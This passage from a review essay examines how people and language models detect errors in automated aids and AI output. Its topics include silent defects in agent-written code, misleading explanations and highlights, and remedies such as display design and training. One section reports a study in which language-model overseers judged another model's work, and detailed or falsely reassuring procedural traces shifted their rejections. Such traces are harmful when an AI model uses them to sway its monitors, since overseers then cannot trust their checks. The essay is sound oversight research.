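Sometimes the only sign that an automated aid has become less reliable is that it makes errors more often. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how far reliability must drop before people report it. They reanalysed their own experiment, in which 60 participants used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches.

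Each participant completed 12 scenarios. A training phase of at least 60 screens introduced the aid at a reliability of 75% or 90%. During the next 100 screens, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become less reliable overall.

The reanalysis estimated the probability that a participant had pressed the button within the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 screens. It used a logistic curve,

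P(report) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β·loss))

where loss is the drop in percentage points, α determines how often people report a failure when there has been no drop, and β determines how quickly reports increase with the size of the drop. Both depend on the starting reliability and the number of screens. Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the drop at which the probability reaches 50%, which is −α/β.

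| Screens inspected | Threshold from 75% reliability | Threshold from 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

Participants needed a smaller drop in reliability when they had inspected more screens. The thresholds for 20 screens are extrapolations, because no scenario had a drop of more than 10 points. The difference between the two starting reliability levels was statistically significant only at 80 and 100 screens.

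A low threshold does not necessarily mean good detection. The curves also give the probability that a typical participant reported a failure within 100 screens:

| Actual drop | Starting at 75% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Participants who started with a 75% reliable aid detected more of the small drops in reliability than those who started at 90%, but they also reported a failure in almost a third of scenarios where nothing had changed. For a 5-point drop, the fitted probabilities correspond to a sensitivity (d') of 1.0 and a response threshold (c) of about zero when reliability started at 75%, and to a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0.6 when it started at 90%. People who started with the better aid therefore needed stronger evidence to report a failure, and they distinguished real drops from chance more accurately.

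Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability creates a strong expectation, so people dismiss early errors as chance, which fits the stricter threshold. The higher sensitivity may have a simpler explanation. Over 100 screens, a drop from 90% to 85% raises the average number of errors from 10 to 15, while a drop from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30. The number also varies more by chance when the aid is less reliable, so five extra errors are harder to notice. If errors occurred at random and someone counted all of them, d' would be about 1.5 for the drop from 90% and 1.1 for the drop from 75%.

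Participants differed greatly in how readily they reported. In the fitted model, the average participant needed a drop of 4.6 points from 90% to reach a 50% probability of reporting after 100 screens, while a participant one standard deviation more reluctant to report needed a drop of 8.3 points. A single threshold is therefore a poor guide to what a particular operator will notice.

Drops are probably harder to notice in a real plant. The participants knew they should look for a decline, which occurred in 8 of their 12 scenarios, and they could inspect every screen for scratches themselves. If the pump is failing in one hour out of 101, and the aid goes from detecting 93% of the faulty hours to detecting 83%, it misses one more faulty hour about every six weeks. The operator learns of that miss only if someone discovers the fault another way.

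## Which surface features mislead people who check AI output?

When a person checks AI-generated text or code, the main source of cues is the output itself. In the cooling plant, vibration is a separate sign that normally rises when the pump fails. But a faulty computer program can have the same tidy layout, sensible names and helpful comments as a correct one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe error detection as identifying inadequate system behaviour and deciding whether to override it, and note that it depends partly on how easy the errors are to detect.

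Surface features are those a person can notice without checking whether the content is right, such as an answer's length, confident wording, a passed test or a highlighted area. Some are valid cues to correctness, but others look the same whether the output is right or wrong.

### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short coding tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote one function per task, which participants could read, test, edit or discuss with it. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed an automatic check. In the remaining two, it had an obvious defect that failed the check, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants had to pass the check before submitting, but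 the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, unsurprisingly, since the comment described the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues give no rate for these. Participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1–5) |
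|---|---|---|
| Merges back-to-back classes that should stay separate | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Drops members from a class list if they attend another class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Keeps the first waiting-list request in the file instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
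| Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were about as confident with the class-merging defect, which almost everyone missed, as with the other defects. Their confidence was therefore little help in judging whether the code worked.

The passed check was a valid but weak cue. Four of the six tasks started with a defect, so the initial probability of a defect was 67%. Passing ruled out the two obvious defects and left two silent defects and two correct functions, so the probability fell to 50%. The check had a likelihood ratio of 1 for distinguishing silent defects from correct code, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did for distinguishing a stuck-open valve from a closed one.

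Participants did not know these proportions, and trusting a passed check may work well elsewhere. If 10% of an agent's code is faulty and the check detects 80% of the faults, about 2% of the code that passes is faulty. Someone used to those conditions would reasonably trust code that passes, but would be badly wrong to do so in an experiment where half of it has a silent defect.

### Generic checks and revealing checks

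In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, participants did more than the required check to evaluate the code, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. The table shows how far they got in the 43 cases they did not resolve.

| Furthest step reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
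| Produced revealing evidence but did not recognise the defect | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A generic check might involve rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. An example without refunds would give the right total with or without this defect, so the result is an irrelevant cue to whether the code handles refunds. A test of cancelled charges would not reveal the defect either, although it concerns a real requirement. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

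In 40 cases, participants examined risks related to the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. The other two successes came from a generic check and from reading and editing the code directly. The main difficulty was therefore choosing what to test, although five participants did not notice the defect that their tests had exposed.

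After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may explain part of this improvement. One participant also said the results had made them suspect a trap, and such suspicion would be less justified where most code is correct.

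Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so they may not have spent twice as long checking. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystrokes and mouse movements are therefore a poor sign of careful checking.

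Participants' sense of how thorough they had been was a better guide to whether they had resolved a defect than their confidence was. The 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. Skilled programmers also did better. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

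A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This effect is far from certain, because only six participants had a correct task in between, and participants overall resolved silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

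The experiment does not show how much the finished look of the code influenced participants. To measure this, researchers would need to give people the same defects in neat and untidy code. Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often participants suspected a defect in correct code, so we can't tell whether people who resolved more defects were better at telling defective code from correct code or just more willing to suspect a defect.

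### Which cues do reviewers say they use?

Programmers who work together usually submit changes as pull requests, which a reviewer must approve before the changes become part of the shared code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review pull requests from people and from AI. Almost 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 11% said they trusted them more.

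The respondents selected every cue that influenced their initial trust. For human-written code, 78% chose the author's track record and 60% the author's experience. For AI-written code, 57.7% chose the size of the change, 57.5% the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32.3% the reputation of the AI tool.

Each of these three cues can be relevant. An expert prompter may give clearer instructions and notice more defects before submitting the code, as the results for advanced programmers in the coding experiment suggest. But expertise is only indirect evidence of the code's quality, since an expert in a hurry may submit code without reading it.

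Reviewers have reason to be more cautious about a large code change, because it has more places for errors and takes longer to check. If each line has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a defect, a 50-line change has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a 500-line change has a 39% chance.

A tool's reputation is probably the weakest of the three for judging a particular change. It may help a reviewer compare two tools, but it cannot help separate one tool's good changes from its bad ones, because it is the same for all of them. It can also become an invalidated cue if the supplier replaces the underlying model and the tool keeps the reputation it earned with the old one.

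All three cues would be irrelevant to a reviewer who fully understood the change and everything it affected. Reviewers rarely have time to reach that understanding, so weak cues can still help them decide where to look first. But it would be a mistake to rely on a good reputation instead of testing the risky parts.

The survey percentages are self-reports, so they don't measure how much each cue affects reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who selected tool reputation may base every decision on it or hardly use it, and some respondents may have described how they think they ought to review. Among the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. These respondents evidently know about the problem, but they may still be misled by such code.

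Experiments on authorship labels illustrate how the trust people say they have in a source can differ from how much its label affects their decisions. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If they also accepted more correct ones, complexity may have made them need stronger evidence before reporting a defect; otherwise, it probably made them worse at telling correct revisions from incorrect ones.

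Other experiments in the same summary did find effects of authorship. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-made. In another, 28 participants inspected and repaired code differently when told that a language model had written it. An authorship label can therefore matter in some tasks, but the general distrust that reviewers report does not reliably predict what they will do.

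### Longer answers and confident wording

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an AI answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others were trivia questions.

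Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people separated right from wrong answers with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the simple signal detection model, it corresponds to a sensitivity of

d' = √2 · z(AUC)

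Participants reached an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60 (d' of 0.3 to 0.4) with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 (d' of 0.9 to 1.1). These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers wanted a wide range of model confidence and selected question sets on which the two models answered only 50% and 55% correctly. Participants who expected an AI system to do better may have been reasonably generalizing from easier questions. But this would not explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

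In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each explanation was either long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or without reasons (9 words). Each question appeared about equally often in each version, so neither length nor wording indicated whether the answer was right.

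Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without reasons, and more confident still when the explanations were long. Their AUC, which measures how well their confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons, with moderate evidence of no real difference. The additional text made people more certain of the answer, which is the reverse of the dilution effect.

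The experiment does not isolate the effect of word count, because longer explanations also contained more reasons, and participants may have responded to what looked like a good argument. They usually lacked the knowledge to evaluate it. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. Someone who knows the subject might find the error in a long explanation because it contains more claims to check.

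Wording also had a strong effect. People were much less confident when the answer expressed uncertainty. That is usually reasonable, but here the researchers had told the model which phrase to use, regardless of its internal confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that the same phrases were now valid cues. In these trials, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy. Their own multiple-choice answers did not become more accurate, probably because someone who knows that answer A is doubtful still does not know whether B, C or D is correct.

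### Highlights that end the search too soon

Some AI systems explain a decision about an image by highlighting the area that influenced it. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested how such highlights affect inspectors. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty bar. A simulated AI system first labelled the chocolate "faulty" or "okay". In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

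The second experiment used only small fractures, which were hard to see. The table shows how often participants made the wrong decision.

| Type of trial | Share of trials | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box on the fault | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, box on an intact bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, AI says "okay" | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
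| No fault, AI says "okay" | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, box on an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Averaged over all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, but participants missed many more faults when the box was in the wrong place. The first experiment, in which the faults were easier to see, showed the same pattern, with misplaced boxes raising the error rate from 17.2% to 27.4%.

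In the trials with a misplaced box, the AI was right that the chocolate was faulty, so a participant who trusted the verdict blindly would have answered correctly. Participants instead seem to have looked at the marked bar, found nothing wrong and rejected the verdict as well as the box. An intact marked bar was a reason to doubt the verdict, but not to reject it. The probability that a mould with a "faulty" verdict contained a fault was 85% before the participant looked at the box. If the marked bar was intact, the probability fell to 50%, because misplaced boxes and false alarms were equally common.

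An ideal inspector would therefore have kept searching as long as time allowed. On trials with a misplaced box, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had only the verdict. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, down from 75%. This drop of 21 percentage points is almost as large as the 25-point rise in errors, so most of the additional errors probably occurred because participants stopped searching too early. Some also looked at the fault and still reported that the chocolate was fine, as happened with the readings in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

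Ending the search early did no harm when the AI had raised a false alarm. Participants decided a second faster with the box than without it and were no less accurate. Ending the search early can therefore save participants time on one kind of AI error and lead them to miss a fault on another, although they see a box around an intact bar in both cases.

At these error rates, the boxes would prevent more missed faults than they caused if at least 45% of boxes on faulty moulds were in the right place. The true minimum could be lower, since people would probably learn to search more carefully if the boxes were often wrong. The researchers positioned the boxes by hand, and a real explanation method may misplace its highlights more or less often, perhaps in ways that are harder to notice than a box around a visibly intact bar.

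### When the checker is a language model

Some organisations use one language model to check another's work. The checking model may receive a procedural trace, which is a written account of the steps the other model supposedly took. Like a long explanation, a trace can look thorough even when the work is poor.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how traces affected five language models acting as overseers. No people did the task. Each model judged whether restaurant recommendations met requirements such as low prices and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement, and if it broke one, a displayed customer review always exposed the error.

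The first model's work came with no trace, a short trace, a detailed trace, or a detailed trace with an added claim that the requirement in question had been re-examined. The researchers made the traces from templates and kept them equally favourable for correct and wrong recommendations, so the traces were irrelevant cues by design.

The overseers detected 99 to 100% of the errors with every kind of trace, including the one with the false claim of checking. But three of the five overseers rejected correct recommendations more often as the traces became more detailed. The table compares the results with no trace and with the most detailed trace, first for reviews that did not name the restaurant they described and then for reviews that did.

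| Overseer | Correct work rejected, reviews without names | Correct work rejected, reviews with names |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two overseers, both Anthropic models, changed little. Without names, their rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and these increases could be due to chance.

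When the restaurant names were missing, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting correct work were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described, which was a fair objection. Adding the names removed this objection, but the traces still increased false rejections in the three susceptible models. In many of the remaining cases, the overseer treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. A detailed trace contains more claims that need confirmation, which may explain why it led to more rejections. However, as with people, the models' stated reasons may not reflect what caused their decisions.

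Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the response threshold and left sensitivity intact. The evidence that sensitivity stayed intact is limited, because the errors were so easy to detect. Overseers missed about 4 of 285 errors when they saw neither a trace nor names, and none when they saw a detailed trace. The estimate of sensitivity (d') depends heavily on those few misses, and with hit rates so close to 100%, a shift towards rejection is hard to distinguish from a loss of sensitivity. A test with errors that are harder to detect would show whether a convincing trace can also cause overseers to miss them.

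The results seem to be the opposite of those from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations increased people's confidence. But the tasks differed in more than whether models or people did the checking. The models had all the evidence and instructions to verify every claim, while most of the people could not judge the explanations they read. With the same reviews and instructions, people might also become more suspicious of a detailed trace, or they might skip the reviews because they read in the trace that someone has already checked them.

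An overseer susceptible to irrelevant cues may be about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. When qwen3-next-80b wrongly rejected a correct recommendation, its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100, compared with 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. For gemma-3-27b, the figures were 75.6 and 91.3, so a person reviewing its decisions could at least start with its less confident rejections.

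## What reduces the use of irrelevant cues?

Removing an irrelevant cue works better than asking people to disregard it. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, compared the two approaches in three experiments with 259 participants. Telling participants to separate useful from useless information did not reduce the dilution effect, which disappeared only when they removed the useless items before making a judgment. The failure of the instructions also counts against the idea that people use irrelevant details because they assume everything they read is relevant, since the instructions should have weakened that assumption.

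In the cooling plant, a designer could remove the staff-meeting banner from the operator's screen. The operator could also cross out the lines of a handover note that are unrelated to the pump, which is closer to what Kemmelmeier's participants did. The lines stay legible for anyone who needs them later, but crossing out works only if the operator recognises them as irrelevant.

### What if the removed item would have revealed a new fault?

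An item that doesn't help operators identify any known fault may still reveal one that nobody foresaw. For example, the speed of the roof fans is unrelated to the pump's condition, but a sudden drop might be the first sign that an electrical room is overheating.

Suppose a fan-speed display lowers an operator's d' from 2 to 1.8, as an irrelevant cue with a weight of one half does. With the threshold midway, hits fall from 84% to 81%, so the operator misses about 3 more of every 100 known faults. Suppose the display would also reveal half of all unforeseen faults, which would otherwise go unnoticed. If all faults are equally serious, removing it then prevents more misses than it causes as long as there are fewer than about 5 unforeseen faults for every 100 known ones. If an unforeseen fault does ten times as much damage, the limit drops to about 1 for every 200. (This ignores false alarms,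 which removal would also reduce.)

Nobody can know these figures in advance, which is a reason to move an item to a second page instead of deleting it. The operator would then see the fan speed only when looking for an explanation, so it could not affect routine judgments. But a second page does not help with an unforeseen fault if the operator has no other reason to open the page.

Software that selects the relevant items has the same problem. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* points out that an algorithm cannot account for all conditions, so its suggestions may mislead people in a situation its designers did not consider. An operator should therefore always be able to view the items the software has hidden.

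### Which changes to the display help?

A designer who keeps an irrelevant item can at least make it less conspicuous. In the earlier SEEV example, stopping the banner from flashing cuts its share of the operator's looks from 37.5% to zero in one version and from 56% to 33% in the other, where the operator still looks at it because it changes often. The designer can then reserve flashing for valid signs that are easy to miss, as with the caution light that helped pilots notice a dead autopilot, though this works only if few things flash.

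Displays should also show the measured state of a component, not just the command sent to it. At Three Mile Island, the operators' display for the relief valve showed only the command. Suppose a valve sticks open after 2% of commands to close, and its position sensor is wrong 1% of the time. If the sensor then reads "closed", the probability that the valve is stuck falls from 2% to 0.02%. If it reads "open", the probability rises to 67%. A third of these warnings would be false, but the operator would have a reason to check the valve. The command should stay on the screen because an "open" reading indicates a fault only if the valve has been commanded to close.

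The position sensor can fail too, so the display should mark readings that are probably invalid. Software can detect some failures by looking for a trace that never moves or for two sensors that disagree. In the juice factory experiment, a mark on the failed display would have spared students the work of finding out which display was wrong.

Such a mark is itself an alarm and can be wrong. Suppose a sensor is faulty in one hour out of 1,000, and the software marks 95% of faulty hours and 1% of sound ones. Only about 9% of the marks would be correct, so an operator who disregarded every marked reading would mostly be discarding good evidence. If the software marked only 0.01% of sound hours, about 90% of the marks would be correct. With less accurate software, it would be safer to label the reading "suspect" and leave it visible.

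The display should also make clear which component each piece of evidence describes. When Chen and colleagues added restaurant names to customer reviews, the three overseer models most affected by traces rejected correct work much less often, even without a trace. In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, giving each room its own voice limited the loss of trust to the faulty room. However, separate labels can mislead people if the components share a part. For example, two pumps with one power supply should not look independent when the power supply is the likely cause of the fault.

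These display changes follow from how the errors arise, but most of the support for them is indirect. None of the sources discussed here reports an experiment in a working control room that compares displays of commanded state with displays of measured state, or marked sensor failures with unmarked ones.

### Telling operators how often an alarm is right

To weigh an alarm properly, operators need to know how often alarms are right, but they have little chance to learn this from experience when faults are rare. In the cooling plant, if the pump is failing in one hour out of 101, the display could show that about 12 of every 100 alarms are real.

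Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, tested likelihood information in an experiment where people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. Participants with this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those without it. The benefit may have been small because participants received feedback on every trial and could work out the alarm's reliability for themselves. Operators who rarely get feedback might benefit more.

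People respond to reliability once they know it. In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that people more often followed alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms was correct. They also cross-checked more when the automation performed worse.

Telling people how reliable an aid is can also make them rely on it more. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Yet the students with the aid believed that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so the correct figure would have given them a reason to trust it more.

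A better statement would compare the aid's accuracy with that of the other evidence. The gauges and map in this experiment were always right, and the students knew it. The aid's recommendation was therefore useful only as a prompt to check them, and it was an irrelevant cue for students who had already read the gauge they needed.

A stated likelihood can also become outdated. If the pump wears and fails more often, a larger share of the same aid's alarms will be real, so someone has to update the figure or it becomes an invalidated cue.

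### Should a baggage screener judge the alarm at all?

An organisation can decide in advance what happens after an alarm, instead of helping operators weigh it. Some airports use systems that mark possible explosives in X-ray images with a red frame. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener inspects the image and decides whether the alarm is correct. In an automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes straight to a secondary search, where staff open the bag or test it for traces of explosives.

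Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied on-screen resolution with 112 professional screeners and analysed data from 99 of them. In the main experiment, each screener searched 534 images for bombs, guns and knives. The system marked 75% of the bombs and gave 32 false alarms. The false alarms were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for another, and split evenly between the two kinds of bag for a third.

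Screeners who saw misplaced alarms had a miss rate for knives about 8 percentage points higher than those whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. The alarm frame was meant to mark explosives, so it was irrelevant to whether the bag contained a knife. It may have drawn attention away from the rest of the image or led screeners to stop searching too soon. Screeners in every group detected 90 to 93% of bombs, with no significant difference between groups.

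Misplaced frames may not explain the whole loss. They appeared on half of the knife images in the second group but only a quarter in the third. If they affected only those images, an overall loss of 8 points would mean a loss of 16 points on those images in the second group and 32 in the third. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners adapted better when every false alarm was misplaced, because they could learn to search for another item. Chance differences between the groups may also have contributed.

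They recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a secondary search and telling screeners to keep inspecting the images for all prohibited items. The experiment did not test this instruction or an automated decision. Either should reduce the harm from misplaced alarms, but a knife may still get through if staff only test the bag for traces of explosives. An automated decision might also help because the system could send the bag on without showing the screener a frame.

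The additional searches take time. With a false alarm rate of 7%, staff would search 70 of every 1,000 harmless bags. Huegli and colleagues give rates of 6 to 20% for modern systems that use several X-ray views, or 60 to 200 searches. Newer scanners based on computed tomography could soon bring the number below 50.

An automated decision also cannot replace the screener. The system missed a quarter of the bombs. Screeners found 90% of all the bombs, so even if they found every one that the system marked, they must have found at least 60% of those it missed.

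### Can training teach people to disregard a cue?

Training can help experienced people use irrelevant information less, but an explanation alone may not be enough. Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, trained 12 student soil judges. The students judged soil texture, to which moisture is irrelevant, and irrelevant information had influenced them in a pretest.

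The lecture the judges had first helped very little. The interactive training that followed significantly reduced the influence of irrelevant information and made their judgments more accurate. Gaeth's dissertation abstract, on the K-State page *Gary Gaeth, Ph.D*, compares the lecture to an ordinary class and the interactive training to a laboratory session with practice. When the researchers retested five of the judges more than a year later, the training still seemed to help.

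Because every judge had the lecture first, some of the improvement may have come from the combination or from repeating the task. The sample of twelve people was also small. The result still fits Kemmelmeier's, since neither a lecture nor an instruction to discriminate did much. For a plant operator, the equivalent would be to judge the same pump readings with loud and quiet fans until the fans no longer affected the answer.

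Skitka found that explaining a bias can reduce one kind of error. In a second experiment with the joystick task, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, but they were told that people tend to rely too much on automation and what errors this causes.

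The group that received training followed an average of 2.59 of 6 false recommendations, compared with 3.31 in the group that only had to check and 3.84 in the group that could check but did not have to. The training did not affect how often students missed events that the aid failed to announce. Adding a second crew member or the word "Verify" beside each recommendation had no significant effect on either type of error.

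Skitka reports that the third group made significantly fewer errors than both others. The published averages and standard deviations support this only for the comparison with the group that could check (p of about 0.004, if the groups were equally large). The difference from the group that had to check could be due to chance (p of about 0.14), so it is uncertain how much the explanation added to the instruction.

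The training may have failed to reduce missed events because operators must remember to check the gauges themselves when the aid is silent, whereas a false recommendation prompts them to look. Checking the gauges regularly might help, but it would use up some of the time that the automation saves.

### Showing operators their own cue weights

An operator who doesn't know that fan noise affects their judgments has no reason to correct for it. *Cognitive feedback in environments characterized by irrelevant information* (1995) describes decision makers as unable to identify and separate the effect of irrelevant information. Cognitive feedback could help by showing people how they weight each cue, how consistently they apply those weights, or what the correct weights are.

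In *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, Durbin (1991) tested whether such feedback helps people ignore irrelevant cues, analysing data from 53 students at a naval college. The students rated job applicants from three scores, trying to match a committee's ratings. All three scores counted equally in 70 practice cases. In each of three later blocks of 26 applicants, a different score became irrelevant, so the experiment also tested how people respond when a cue stops being valid.

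Everyone could see the committee's ratings on request. Half of the students could also see a chart of their own weights and the committee's weights. The table shows the average correlation between the students' ratings and the committee's.

| Task and feedback | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More predictable, with weights | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| More predictable, ratings only | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
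| Less predictable, with weights | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Less predictable, ratings only | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Students who could see the weights did better in every block. In Durbin's figures, their accuracy fell from block to block in the more predictable task, although he writes that it improved.

The chart showed the committee's weights alongside the person's own, which revealed which score was irrelevant, so these results do not show that seeing one's own weights helps. According to Durbin's review of earlier research, information about the correct weights is enough by itself to change people's judgments. Feedback about a person's own weights would need to be tested separately.

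The chart also made small weights look smaller, because it showed each weight's square as a share of the sum of the squares. Weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 appeared as about 76%, 19% and 5%. A student who still gave an irrelevant score a quarter of the main score's weight might therefore have thought they had almost stopped using it.

Five pump failures in a plant are far too few to calculate the correct weights. But engineers may know from the design that fan noise should have a weight of zero. They could estimate the operator's weights from 100 ratings in a simulator and show the operator that the noise had a weight of, say, 0.3 in those ratings. The engineers would have to be sure that the noise has no indirect connection with the pump, or the feedback might teach the operator to ignore a valid cue.

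### Practising with failed instruments

Experience with a failed instrument should help operators recognise the next failure and become familiar with the backup, but the evidence is indirect. In the juice factory, students whose colour display failed after they had practised with it did better with each round. In the rail simulation by Brouwers and colleagues, the students who had been quickest to use the pattern were misled only the first time it changed.

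The practice should vary which instrument fails and how. If the flow meter fails in every session, operators may learn only to distrust flow meters. Some sessions should have no failures, because frequent failures could teach operators to suspect working instruments. Students in Skitka's experiments knew their aid was imperfect and still followed many of its false recommendations, so knowing that failures are possible is evidently not enough preparation.

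### Requiring a check that can reveal the fault

A procedure can require a check before the operator acts, but the check is useful only if its result depends on whether the fault is present. Rereading a flow meter that has drifted will give the same wrong figure. A portable meter clamped to the pipe should give a different figure if the fixed meter is wrong and the same figure if the flow has really fallen.

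The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports this distinction. Participants usually recognised a defect once they had produced evidence that could reveal it, but many made only generic checks. For each likely fault, a procedure could therefore name the test to run and the result to expect. It should also require a comparison when a result has several possible explanations, as when the shuddering stopped in the Kegworth accident.

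Such a list covers only faults someone has foreseen. Operators may also follow it without thinking, as some of the students in Skitka's experiment may have done when told they must check. Writing down the reading before acting could make it harder for operators to look at it without taking it in, although they might still write down the value they expect.

Checks also take time. If the aid sounds 80 alarms in 1,000 hours and each check takes five minutes, the operator spends less than seven hours on checks, which is acceptable in the cooling plant. A pilot with a failing engine may not have five minutes, so an emergency procedure can include only checks the pilot has time to do.

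### Judging before seeing the automation's answer

An operator who judges before seeing the automation's answer can use the raw evidence without that answer affecting where they look or how they interpret it. In a study by Kong and colleagues, online workers judged first and became more accurate after seeing a language model's response, although they gave it too little weight. No comparison group saw the response first, so the study does not show whether the order helped or whether it caused the workers to give the response too little weight.

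Having the operator judge before seeing the aid's answer does not make the two judgments independent. If both rely on the same vibration sensor, they will agree whenever it gives a false but plausible reading. The operator should therefore also know which readings the aid used.

Having people make a judgment before they see the system's advice may suit some tasks better than others. A first diagnosis from a few gauges might take only seconds. In a visual search, this order would delay the main benefit of an accurate pointer, which is to save people from searching the whole scene. A baggage screener could inspect every image without help and then see the system's marks, but each bag would take longer.

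### Does accountability help or harm?

Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone else, can increase the influence of irrelevant information. They told some of their 160 students that they would be interviewed about their judgments, and assured the others that their answers were confidential. The table shows how far the students' predictions of a grade average were from 3.0, the figure they were told to use if they had no useful information.

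| Information about the student | Confidential | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |
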